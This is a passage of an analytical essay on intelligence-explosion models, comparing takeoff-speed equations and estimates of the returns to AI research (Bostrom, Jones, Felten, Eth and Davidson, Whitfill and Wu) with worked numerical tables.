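Bostrom also expected people to put in more effort once a system showed promise. The same notes compare this with renewable energy, where public funding rose steeply around the oil crisis of 1979 but several measures of technical progress continued in almost straight lines. One example proves little about AI, but it shows that more money does not always bring visibly faster progress.

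### The switch model's 12 years

In Kendiukhov's switch model, AI takes over all the engineering once it matches people. This happens after 9.97 years, and the model reaches infinity 2.16 years later. Counting from 2019, Kendiukhov put the singularity around 2030, though he called this a lower bound.

The 2.16 years does not depend on how far ahead of machines people were at the start. The pace does not change at the moment of the handover, because the machine is exactly as good an engineer as the human it replaces. But the next doubling takes 13 months instead of 18, and each one after that takes half as long as the one before. The total is always 1.44 times the old doubling time, which for 18 months is 2.16 years.

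The hundredfold human lead came from dividing 10^19 operations per second, a median estimate for the brain, by the 10^17 of the supercomputer Summit. About 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips together reach 10^19, and Nvidia sold the equivalent of more than 50,000 in a single quarter of 2022. By this measure, AI reached parity in 2022 at the latest, and the model should have reached infinity by about 2024. (Summit's figure is for more precise arithmetic, so the comparison somewhat favors the newer chips.) But people still did most AI research in 2025. The estimate failed mainly because equal computing power did not bring equal intelligence, as Kendiukhov had warned it might not.

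He also assumed that AI's growth rate is proportional to the intelligence of the engineer, which makes p equal to 2 after the handover. With the same pace of growth at parity, AI's intelligence would reach infinity 4.3 years after parity if p is 1.5 and about 22 years after if p is 1.1, but would never reach it if p is 1.

Random fluctuations make the date even less certain. Kendiukhov simulated adding noise to a hyperbola that would otherwise have reached infinity in 25 periods. Some runs exploded after about 26 periods, others after 85 or 180, and some did not explode within the 200 periods simulated. With large enough fluctuations, a hyperbola can look like an exponential, so a noisy record of steady growth does not rule out hyperbolic growth.

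### The assumption that makes takeoff sudden

In Kendiukhov's model, the machine share jumps instantly from zero to one, but the takeoff still lasts more than two years. The jump replaces human effort without adding to it. If people kept working while AI's contribution grew alongside theirs, as in Bostrom's equation, the same inputs would lead to a singularity after 10 years instead of 12, but there would be more warning. Research would be running 10 per cent faster five years before the singularity, whereas in Kendiukhov's model nothing unusual happens until two years before.

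A takeoff within days requires a large amount of machine effort to be added at once to what people supply, which copying an AI could provide. Suppose 1,000 researchers double an AI's capability every 18 months, and the AI contributes nothing to research until it equals one of them. Its owners then run many copies, each worth one researcher, and Bostrom's second equation applies from then on.

| Copies on the first day | Machine share on the first day | Time to infinity |
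|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 15 years |
| 1,000 | 50% | 18 months |
| 10,000 | 91% | 2.5 months |
| 100,000 | 99% | 8 days |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 19 hours |

A single human-level machine would therefore not cause a sudden takeoff, but a million of them could. How sudden the takeoff is depends more on the jump than on the singularity. If difficulty stayed constant, growth would only be exponential, but a million copies would still raise the AI's capability a thousandfold in under six days. If difficulty rose in proportion to capability, the same gain would take them about 26 months.

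Enough hardware for a large jump may already exist. If a human-level AI researcher needs 10^16 operations per second, the chips that OpenAI used for research in 2025 could run about 170,000 copies. But the first such system might need far more computing power, and running copies would leave fewer chips for experiments. Yudkowsky's own remarks about population also make it doubtful that a million researchers accomplish a thousand times as much as a thousand do, as the table assumes.

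### Gradual automation and the last bottleneck

The most direct objection to the jump is that machines have been taking over the work for decades. Nobody designs a modern chip by hand, and programmers have long used programs to write programs. On this view, the machine share of the work will rise continuously, rather than jump when AI arrives as a complete researcher. In Bostrom's second example, the share takes almost five years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent.

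*Superintelligence 6* uses Google to show how weak the feedback is at first. If the company made its search engine 10 per cent faster to use, and its employees spent half a per cent of their working time searching, they would save 0.05 per cent of their time and make their next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. A 10 per cent improvement would make employees almost 10 per cent more productive only if Google's products supported nearly everything they did.

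Defenders of a sudden takeoff can reply that automation has little effect until the last human bottleneck is removed. Suppose the machine share now means the fraction of research tasks that machines do, and that machines do these tasks instantly. If people still do one tenth of the original work, research is at most 10 times faster. If they do one hundredth, it is at most 100 times faster, and the limit disappears only when they do none. Research can therefore speed up very abruptly at the end even if the machine share rises smoothly.

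But if machines take over the tasks one at a time, research becomes 10 and then 100 times faster while people are still involved, which everyone would notice. The reply supports a takeoff without warning only if machines take over a large part of the work at once. This could happen if many of the remaining tasks depended on the same missing ability, such as judging which experiments are worth running. Good described a similar division of labour in 1965, giving machines the advantage in routine calculation and people the advantage in imagination (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good*). If imagination took up half of research time and only people could supply it, machines could at most double the speed of research until a machine acquired imagination too.

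Even once people no longer slow research down, it still has to wait for experiments to finish and for factories to make chips.

### Can one project outrun the world?

In their long debate about sudden takeoffs, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed more about where AI would bring much faster growth than about whether it would. Hanson expected the whole economy to speed up. He did not see how one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could overtake everyone else within weeks. A project with a thousandth of the world's research capacity would have to double its capacity ten times to catch up. To catch up in four weeks, it would have to double about every three days.

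Hanson reasoned that intelligence is a name for being good at many different mental tasks, each of which depends on its own tools and tricks. To become much better at innovation in general, a project would have to improve thousands of these, while the rest of the world was improving them too. He compared imagining a lone superintelligence to hearing in the year 1000 that industry was coming and picturing a blacksmith forging it in his workshop, when it actually took thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

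Yudkowsky answered that an AI can reinvest its gains directly in its own thinking, which no company or country has been able to do. Bostrom added that even a moderate takeoff could leave rivals behind. If a project takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence, a six-month lead lets it finish three months before its closest rival reaches the crossover.

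*Superintelligence 6* argues that Bostrom's case is weakest on the period before the crossover, the point at which a system does most of the work of improving itself. His feedback loop explains fast growth after that point, but he gives little reason to expect one project to reach it quickly.

AI development has since become more concentrated than Hanson imagined. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone had about 8 per cent of all AI chips sold. But it depended on other companies for chips, factories and electricity, as he would have expected. A broad economy could still grow explosively. Kendiukhov showed that if AI and economic output each grow in proportion to the product of the two, both become infinite at a finite date, even though no machine improves itself.

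The two sides also tend to differ about what limits progress in general. One view is that human thinking is by far the main bottleneck, so machines that surpass it will set off an explosion. The other is that it is one bottleneck among many, along with energy, materials, instruments and machine tools. Supporters of the second view point out that computers have far outdone people at arithmetic since about 1950, while the growth of the world economy slowed from more than 5 per cent a year in the 1960s to about 3 per cent in the 2010s.

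Proponents of a sudden takeoff reply that arithmetic was never the skill that mattered, and that growth will take off when machines surpass people at the skills that limit research, perhaps planning or programming. This reply makes their view hard to test, because they can explain any past failure of growth to accelerate by saying that machines still lacked the right skill. The slowdown is better evidence against explosive growth in the whole economy than against explosive growth in AI software, which needs far less new machinery.

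### Felten's case against faster-than-exponential growth

The Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten rejected the claim of faster-than-exponential growth. He wrote in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows that way over time. Paul Christiano replied in the comments that human population once grew by 0.001 per cent a year, then by 0.01, 0.1 and 1 per cent. These figures show enough acceleration to refute Felten's generalisation, though the ancient ones don't establish that growth was hyperbolic.

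Felten also argues that even exponential growth need not feel like an explosion, since Moore's law improved computers ten-billion-fold without fundamentally changing human life. Machine intelligence might not grow exponentially at all. The second Princeton CITP post shows that chess programs gained Elo points in almost a straight line for over 30 years, while their hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. Felten suggests that if designing machines were like chess, the rate of improvement would rise only with the logarithm of the designer's intelligence. Intelligence at time T would then grow roughly as T log T, barely faster than a straight line.

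Suppose intelligence starts at 2.7 and initially rises by 1 unit a year. It would reach 1,000 after 997 years at a constant pace, after 176 years with Felten's logarithmic feedback, and after 16 years if the pace rose in proportion to intelligence. Self-improvement in Felten's model therefore speeds up growth a great deal without causing an intelligence explosion.

Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) responds to readers who objected that Elo is a logarithmic scale. In *Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten warns that claims such as "intelligence is increasing exponentially" run into serious measurement difficulties, and he discusses error rates, which raise the same problem. An improvement from 99 to 99.9 per cent accuracy can be described as a gain of less than one percentage point or as a tenfold reduction in errors.

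Felten considered whether designing machines is like chess to be a question for computational complexity theory, the study of how much more a program can achieve with more computing power. He found diminishing returns very plausible but said nobody could be sure. That uncertainty is enough to cast doubt on Good's "unquestionably", because even if a machine is better than people at designing machines, each further improvement can still be harder than the last.

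## How diminishing returns turn machine takeover into power-law growth

Economists have a standard equation for research that gets harder as it goes along. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, changed an earlier model that had predicted faster growth in economies with more researchers, because the record of the industrialised countries did not fit that prediction. In the notation that Ord uses, the central equation is

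dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ sets how productive each of them is.

The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work, which economists call the stepping-on-toes effect. For example, several firms may race for the same patent, and most of that effort adds nothing. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 per cent if λ is 1/2.

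The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, an effect economists call fishing out. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β. If β is 1, the growth rate halves each time A doubles, so A rises by the same absolute amount every year. Solomonoff's assumption that computing costs fall at a rate proportional to the number of researchers corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0, which means no fishing out.

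### From human to machine research

To apply the equation to AI, let A be computational efficiency, and let C be the computing power available for research, in units that make CA the number of human researchers the machines are worth. Ord's version has only AI labour, L = CA. Adding a constant number of people, H, gives

L = H + CA

The machine share here means machines' share of research labour, CA/(H + CA). C is fixed for now, so this share grows only because the machines' software becomes more efficient.

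While people do nearly all the work, L is close to H and the equation integrates to

A^β = A₀^β + βδH^λ t

The right-hand side rises linearly with t, so A grows roughly as t^(1/β). This power-law growth has no upper limit, so CA will eventually pass H however large β is.

Once machines do nearly all the work, L is close to CA, and

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The feedback exponent p has risen from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β, because every gain in efficiency now also adds researchers. If β is larger than λ, p is below 1 and A grows as t^(1/(β−λ)). If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If β is smaller than λ, A reaches infinity at a finite date.

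The table shows two cases with λ = 1. Both start with machines doing a tenth of the research and efficiency growing at one doubling a year.

| | β = 1.25 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth while people dominate | t^0.8 | t^1.25 |
| Crossover | 12 years | 6.5 years |
| Machine share 90% | 67 years | 18 years |
| Machine share 99% | 204 years | 29 years |
| p after the takeover | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| Growth after the takeover | t^4 | Infinite after 48 years |

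Machines take over in both cases. With β = 1.25, the takeover makes a large difference, because growth as t^4 soon far exceeds growth as t^0.8. But each doubling of efficiency still takes 19 per cent longer than the one before.

At the crossover, progress has slowed in both cases, to one doubling every 8.7 years with β = 1.25 and one every 3.2 years with β = 0.8. When A rises by 1 per cent, research labour rises by 1 per cent times the machine share, which raises the percentage growth rate by λ times that amount. The same rise in A makes new ideas harder to find, which lowers the growth rate by β per cent. The growth rate therefore falls until the machine share reaches β/λ, which is 80 per cent in the explosive case (β = 0.8). With β = 1.25 it never stops falling, because the machine share can't exceed 100 per cent.

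In the explosive case, efficiency grows more slowly than it did at the start even when machines do 99 per cent of the research. Growth returns to one doubling a year only after efficiency has risen 100,000-fold. That takes about 41 years, and efficiency becomes infinite 7 years later. Slowing progress at the crossover would therefore be weak evidence about whether an explosion was coming.

### How duplication limits a jump in labour

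Power-law growth can begin fast enough to count as a sudden takeoff by the usual definition. Suppose efficiency has been doubling every year and AI suddenly multiplies research labour a thousandfold. With λ = 1 and β = 1.25, efficiency grows a thousandfold in ten days, although p is only 0.75. The next thousandfold gain takes another 55 days.

The ten-day figure depends heavily on assuming that researchers never duplicate one another's work. If λ is 1/2 and β is still 1.25, a thousand times as many researchers make progress only 32 times as fast. The feedback exponent drops to 0.25, and the first thousandfold gain takes almost 11 years.

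One commenter on *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* tried an online takeoff model by the researcher Tom Davidson. The commenter found it hard to choose settings that kept software from improving by several orders of magnitude in a single year, before levelling off, once AI could do everything people do. This is one user's experience with one model, but it fits the arithmetic above. Diminishing returns may stop growth from accelerating for ever and still allow a very large initial burst.

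### What growing inputs do

In the model so far, the number of people and the computing power are fixed. In reality, both have grown for decades, and AI computing capacity has recently been doubling about every nine months. Growth in these inputs can keep efficiency rising exponentially even when p is below 1.

Before machines matter, let the number of researchers grow at a rate n. The percentage growth rate of A is δL^λ A^(−β). More researchers push it up at the rate λn, while harder ideas push it down at β times the growth rate itself. The two cancel when A grows at the rate

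λn/β

The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research, or r, is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of research effort. With λ = 1 and β = 1.25, r is 0.8, so if the number of researchers doubles every year, efficiency doubles every 15 months.

Jones likewise concluded that a whole economy's long-run growth depends on how fast its population grows, because a fixed number of researchers could not keep technology growing exponentially. As Ord explains, Jones suggested that better technology had itself allowed the population to grow.

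After the takeover, computing power plays the part that population did. If C grows at a rate c and β is larger than λ, efficiency settles into growth at the rate

λc/(β − λ)

With the same λ and β, efficiency grows four times as fast as computing power, so if computing power doubles every year, efficiency doubles every three months. The multiple is large because software gains add to the supply of machine researchers, which offsets most of the fishing-out effect.

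Growth can accelerate for years on the way to this steady rate. If efficiency is doubling once a year when machines take over, it will be doubling twice a year after 1.6 years and three times a year after 3.2 years, and the rate will then level off towards four. Someone who fitted dA/dt = kA^p to the early data and ignored the growth in computing power would find a p above 1 and predict a singularity, even though the true p is 0.75. To estimate p correctly, they would have to separate the gains from extra computing power from the gains from better software.

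If the inputs then stop growing, the exponential turns into a power law. Suppose efficiency has settled at four doublings a year when the supply of new chips dries up and C stays where it is. From then on,

A = A₀(1 + 0.693t)^4

with t in years. In the first year efficiency rises about 8-fold instead of 16-fold. After ten years, it has doubled 12 times instead of 40.

A hiring freeze before the takeover would do more damage. Efficiency would grow 256-fold in ten years if the number of researchers doubled every year, but only about fivefold if hiring stopped, because better software would not create new researchers to make up for those not hired.

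Growing computing power has a different effect when p is 1 or more. If λ equals β, exponential growth in computing power makes the growth rate rise exponentially, which is the double-exponential growth that Kurzweil proposed. If β is smaller than λ, growing computing power brings the singularity sooner, and freezing computing power delays it but does not prevent it.

### A toy model with one exponent

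A simpler model puts all the diminishing returns into one number. Let R be the amount of AI research done so far and I the intelligence of the AI doing it. More intelligent AI does research faster, and accumulated research makes AI more intelligent:

dR/dt = I

I = R^α

For α below 1, intelligence grows roughly as t^(α/(1−α)).

| Relation between intelligence and research | Growth in intelligence |
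|---|---|
| I = R^(1/3) | As the square root of t |
| I = R^(1/2) | A straight line |
| I = R^(2/3) | As t^2 |
| I = R | Exponential |
| I = R^2 | Infinite at a finite date |

If intelligence rises only with the logarithm of research, it is still below 17 after a million units of time. If it rises as research to the power α, the model is Jones's equation after the takeover, with λ = 1 and β = 1/α. In Moravec's square-root case, α = 1/2, so β = 2.

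Many technical improvements give percentage gains rather than constant absolute gains, as in Moravec's relation V = exp(W). The model then reaches a singularity even if each improvement takes as much work as the last. The table seems to make an explosion unlikely only if we treat a constant absolute gain as the natural upper limit, since even exponential growth requires the millionth unit of research to add as much intelligence as the first. Percentage gains can diminish while absolute gains do not, and α is below 1 only when absolute gains diminish.

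The shape of the growth curve also depends on what we measure. When α is 1/2, intelligence grows linearly with time, while accumulated research grows as the square of time, and perhaps what the AI knows how to do does too.

### Simulations in which improvement stops

The novelist Ramez Naam argued for a bleaker result in two guest posts for the science-fiction writer Charlie Stross, which Gwern quotes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Naam thought the difficulty of designing a mind probably rises faster than the mind's intelligence, as with many problems in chemistry. If it rises as the square of intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself.

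Paul Baumbart, a reader of Naam's, simulated this idea with several difficulty curves. In every version, an AI of intelligence 1 could create one of intelligence 2. Naam reported that under almost any curve where difficulty rose more than proportionally with intelligence, the gains shrank until intelligence settled at a fixed level. The simulations left out general hardware improvements over time.

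Jones's equation also has diminishing returns, yet its growth never stops. The outcome depends largely on whether each machine builds on earlier research or starts again. Suppose difficulty rises as the square of intelligence, as in Naam's example. If every machine has to design its successor from scratch within a fixed time, intelligence over successive rounds is 1, 2, 2.8, 3.4, 3.7 and so on, never exceeding 4. If each machine instead adds to its predecessors' work, the series is 1, 2, 3.2, 4.4, 5.7, and it keeps rising, eventually by about 1.5 a round. Only the second version resembles how people do research, since engineers rarely throw away the previous design.

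Gwern makes a similar objection to the 70 per cent figure, because an AI could easily copy itself to produce a successor exactly as intelligent as itself. Gwern also objects that the simulations fix the amount of computation, whereas an AI could try to get more if each further gain needed it. In Jones's equation, C would grow, and efficiency could then grow exponentially. How suddenly this could happen would depend on how fast anyone could obtain the chips.

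Naam also appealed to computational complexity theory. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities, for example, quickly becomes intractable as the list gets longer. Gwern replies that such results usually concern exact answers in the worst case. By 2007, programmers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible length. Complexity theory also ignores constant factors, so a problem can have the same complexity on two machines even if one runs a thousand times faster.

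Gwern also objects to inferring safety from slow growth. An AI only needs to be much more intelligent than people to be dangerous, and its intelligence could level off well above theirs. A modest advantage on each task can also add up. In 2016 the strongest chess program had an Elo rating 476 points above the world champion's highest rating. Its expected score was about 94 per cent in a single game, but it could expect to win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Millions of copies of a human-level AI could also change society without any of them becoming more intelligent.

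Brains illustrate the same point. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat's. Gwern thinks each added neuron probably brought less than the one before, yet humans, unlike cats, transformed the planet.

These are good reasons not to infer safety from a difficulty curve, but they don't show that self-improvement would be fast. Copying preserves intelligence without raising it, and the chess example is about the effects of an advantage, not how quickly a machine could gain one. Hertling (2014), in *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*, disagreed with Naam about the likely timing but didn't claim to have proved him wrong. He compared the question to Drake's equation for the number of alien civilisations, which multiplies several quantities that nobody knows precisely.

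### The evidence that ideas are getting harder to find

The best-known evidence for fishing out comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the growth each one produces, or research productivity. Across the industries, products and firms studied, research effort rose substantially while research productivity fell sharply. Keeping up the regular doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

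This is strong evidence against β = 0, and so against Solomonoff's version of the feedback loop. It also shows that past exponential progress depended on growing research effort. If the number of chip researchers had stayed at its early-1970s level, density would now be growing much more slowly.

The evidence does not show that p is below 1, which would require β to be larger than λ. The chip figures suggest the opposite. Chip density doubled about 20 times in four decades, while research effort rose 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore accompanied nearly five doublings of density. If r is 4.8 and λ is 1, β is about 0.2 and p would be about 1.8 after a machine takeover, which is high enough for an explosion even though chips are the most famous example of ideas getting harder to find.

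If the same 18-fold increase in research had brought only a tenfold improvement in another field, r would be 0.8 there. With λ = 1, that gives β = 1.25, so machines take over and growth becomes a power law instead. Research productivity falls in both fields, so distinguishing them requires knowing how much improvement the extra research produced.

There are other problems with applying the chip figures to AI. They give only the ratio of λ to β. If λ were 1/2, β would be about 0.1 and p about 1.4, which still produces a singularity, but a later one for the same starting pace. The calculation also assumes that denser chips would increase research labour in proportion, although someone would first have to build factories to make them. Finally, the figures come from research that people did while large improvements were physically possible. β may change as chips approach their physical limits,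 and machines may duplicate one another's work more or less than people do.

AI software may have a very different β from chips. To find out, researchers have to compare the growth of software efficiency with the growth of the effort that went into it.

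## Estimates for AI research done by humans and AI together

### Returns to research in AI software

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) imagine an AI system that can do every task in AI research. Machines therefore do nearly all the research labour from the start. Eth and Davidson hold the stock of chips fixed to see whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating. The answer depends on r, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. People did nearly all of the past research, so using past data to estimate r means assuming that machines will face the same diminishing returns.

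As with the chip figures, the simplest calculation divides the doubling time of research effort by the doubling time of efficiency. The best data come from image recognition. Epoch AI found that the computing power it takes to train a system to a given accuracy halved about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. To measure effort, Epoch counted the people who had published papers on both computer vision and deep learning, the technique behind today's large neural networks. Its median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90 per cent range from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson collected rougher figures from other fields:

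| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Most of these estimates are weak evidence about modern AI. The programs for chess, linear programming and logic problems did not use deep learning, and the figure for reinforcement learning measures savings in data rather than computing power. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divided a typical improvement of 28 per cent a year by the growth of about 7 per cent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. They advise treating the result with particular caution.

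Even the image-recognition figure measures the compute needed to train a system, while the feedback loop depends on how many copies of the trained system a given set of chips can run. Training and running efficiency seem to improve at similar rates, though. OpenAI found that efficiency doubled every 16 months for training image-recognition systems and every 15 months for running them.

Eth and Davidson then adjusted the estimate. Developers improve a system after training it, for example with better prompts or software that lets it use tools, and counting these gains might double r. Counting new abilities, which efficiency figures don't measure, might double it again. Their best guess for r was therefore between 1 and 4. They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers gained computing power for experiments every year, but researchers with a fixed stock of chips would not.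 They gave no single central value.

All these adjustments are judgements, and any one of them could reverse the conclusion. For example, halving the image-recognition figure of 1.4 gives 0.7, which changes the predicted outcome from an explosion to a slowdown. Eth and Davidson put the chance of an explosion with fixed hardware at 30 to 60 per cent if nobody intervenes to prevent it.

### Why r above 1 means acceleration

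When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling of efficiency takes more work, and how much more depends on r. If it takes less than twice as much work as the last doubling, the larger workforce finishes it in less time.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a single AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If each doubling instead takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into 8 months.

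If researchers never duplicate one another's work, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The feedback exponent p is then 2 − 1/r, so p is above 1 exactly when r is above 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month, as in Eth and Davidson's examples.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | p | Result with fixed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 0 | 13-fold growth in a year |
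| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 0.57 | 46-fold growth in a year |
| 1 | Equally long | 1 | 4,096-fold growth in a year |
| 1.4 | 0.82 times as long | 1.29 | Infinite after 5.6 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 1.5 | Infinite after 3.4 months |

Their range of 0.5 to 2 covers the whole table, from a straight line to a singularity within four months.

Eth and Davidson compare the first year's gain at r = 0.7 with the current yearly gain from better software and more hardware combined. The second year would bring only a fourfold gain.

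At r = 1.4, duplicated work with λ = 1/2 would delay the singularity from 5.6 months to 10.6 months. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, which *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites, Phil Trammell argued that limits on working in parallel could delay a singularity even after AI has taken over research.

The value of r cannot stay above 1 forever, because it would fall to zero once software reached its physical limits and research could bring no further progress. Eth and Davidson think these limits are far away. If a brain performs 10^15 operations per second, a person's first thirty years take about 10^24 operations. When they wrote, developers were training the largest AI systems with close to 10^26. Matching human learning efficiency would therefore have been about a hundredfold improvement, and nothing suggests that people are the most efficient learners possible.

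### How much progress could fit into a year?

The distance to those limits determines how large an explosion could get. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated this for a fixed stock of chips. They measured the outcome in years of AI progress at the recent pace, counting gains from both software and hardware. In each run they drew three uncertain quantities at random:

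| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Speed-up of software progress when AI takes over the research | 2 to 32 times |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software | 6 to 16 years of recent progress |

They concluded that AI would probably (about 60 per cent) make more than three years of progress in less than one year. They put the chance of more than ten years of progress in that time at about 20 per cent.

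The simulation starts with an AI that can do all the research. If people keep working and nobody duplicates anyone's work, an initial eightfold speed-up means that AI supplies seven times as much research labour as people do, or 88 per cent of the total. After three more doublings of efficiency, AI's share is 98 per cent. Human labour therefore becomes a negligible part of the total within weeks or months, and growth follows the equation for machine research alone.

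The middle case assumes an eightfold speed-up and r = 1.2, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency doubled every six months before the speed-up, as Eth and Davidson estimate, it would then double in about three weeks. Without a limit on software, efficiency would become infinite in about seven months. With a limit, growth is hyperbolic at first and then levels off, and the amount of progress the explosion brings depends on where the limit is.

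The limit is the least certain of the three quantities. In the discussion below the online version, one of the two researchers said the estimate came from interviews about how far efficiency could exceed the brain's, followed by reviews of the results. He called these estimates "especially speculative" and conceded that the real uncertainty is much wider than the range in the simulation. A wider range would raise the probability of a dramatic explosion above 20 per cent, but it would also make it more likely that software runs out of improvements early.

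### When people still do part of the work

Before AI can do all the research, it will do some of it. Suppose it takes over a fraction f of the work, so that f is the machine share here, and does that part s times as fast as people did. People need as long as before for the rest. A project that used to take one year then takes (1 − f) + f/s years, and the total speed-up is

1/((1 − f) + f/s)

Even if AI finishes its part instantly, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of the work AI does, so the limit is tenfold when people keep a tenth of the work. This is Amdahl's law, named after Gene Amdahl, who applied it to computers with many processors.

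| Share of the work AI does | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Automating the last human tasks speeds up research most when AI is very fast. Raising AI's share of the work from 90 to 99 per cent makes research less than twice as fast if AI works at ten times human speed, but ten times as fast if AI works instantly.

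Eth and Davidson describe the same limit in terms of effort. Once AI does 95 per cent of the tasks, people can all move to the remaining 5 per cent, which then receive 20 times as much human effort. That makes the remaining work 20 times faster only if people can divide it up without getting in one another's way. If λ is 1/2, the extra effort makes it only about 4.5 times faster.

The limit of 1/(1 − f) can also be too strict, because it assumes that research needs every task in a fixed proportion. A team with unlimited free programming might test a hundred designs instead of thinking hard about which one to test. Benjamin Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, therefore argues that how much AI speeds up research depends on the strength of bottlenecks, as well as on the share of tasks that AI performs and its productivity at them.

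Economists measure the strength of a bottleneck with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If one input becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to another, a cost-minimising company will use σ per cent less of it relative to the other. If σ is 0, the company needs both inputs in fixed proportions. If σ is between 0 and 1, more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other only up to a point. If σ is above 1, enough of one input can make up for any shortage of the other.

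For tasks with σ between 0 and 1, the maximum speed-up is 1/(1 − f) raised to the power 1/(1 − σ). With f = 0.9, it is 10 if σ is 0 and 100 if σ is 1/2. The maximum is still finite, but it depends on σ, which nobody has measured for the tasks of AI research.

In reality, f would keep rising as AI improved. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by having better technology both make AI researchers cheaper to run and shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. Suppose σ is 1/2 and the cost of running AI researchers halves with every doubling of technology. If each doubling also removes 29 per cent of the remaining human-only tasks, the maximum speed-up doubles too. The limit set by human-only tasks then rises as fast as AI labour grows, and an explosion requires only that r be above 1.

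If each doubling removes only 16 per cent of the human-only tasks, the maximum speed-up rises by 41 per cent, and an explosion requires an r above 2. In both cases, the machine share of tasks approaches one but never reaches it. Growth can therefore be explosive without complete automation, as long as the share of tasks left to humans shrinks fast enough. This model leaves out any shortage of computing power for training and experiments, which may be a more serious bottleneck than the remaining human tasks.

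### Researchers without experiments

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, so a million new machine researchers could not run more experiments of the same size without more chips. Whether they could still achieve more depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out what different elasticities would imply and then tried to estimate the actual value.

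They replace the labour in Jones's equation with a mixture of research computing K and research labour L:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight of computing in the mixture. L is the number of human researchers plus the number of AI copies that the chips can run, so the AI share of L rises as software becomes more efficient. The next table gives both inputs equal weight, holds K fixed and increases L.

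| Elasticity σ | Effective research with 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 1/2 | 1.98 times | 2.00 times |

Whitfill and Wu find that if σ is above 1, an explosion requires the usual condition that β be smaller than λ, or r above 1. If σ equals 1, labour counts only in proportion to its weight, so with a weight of one half, r must be above 2. If σ is below 1, effective research has a ceiling, and an explosion requires a negative β, which means that each discovery makes the next one easier. But with a negative β, a fixed number of human researchers would produce an explosion even without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

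To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies had responded to prices. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and a high σ means that companies responded by using far more of it per employee. They assembled 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. If σ is that high, researchers and computing power are easy to substitute for each other, and a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion.

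Whitfill and Wu also counted experiments instead of computing power, because a useful experiment may have to grow as the best models grow. They divided a company's research computing by the computing used to train its main models, which gives the number of experiments it can run near the frontier. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is close to zero, adding a million researchers would achieve almost nothing without more experiments.

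Both estimates describe companies that spent a falling share of their budget on wages. They conflict because one uses the price of computing power, which fell relative to wages, and the other uses the price of a frontier experiment, which rose. If computing is getting cheaper, companies that spend a growing share on it are using it in place of people, but if it is getting more expensive, they are spending more because people cannot replace it.

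The data do not show which of these explanations is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption forces the number of frontier experiments to be constant. It also puts the same training figures on both sides of the equation, so the fact that the second version accounts for 98 per cent of the variation is not evidence for it.

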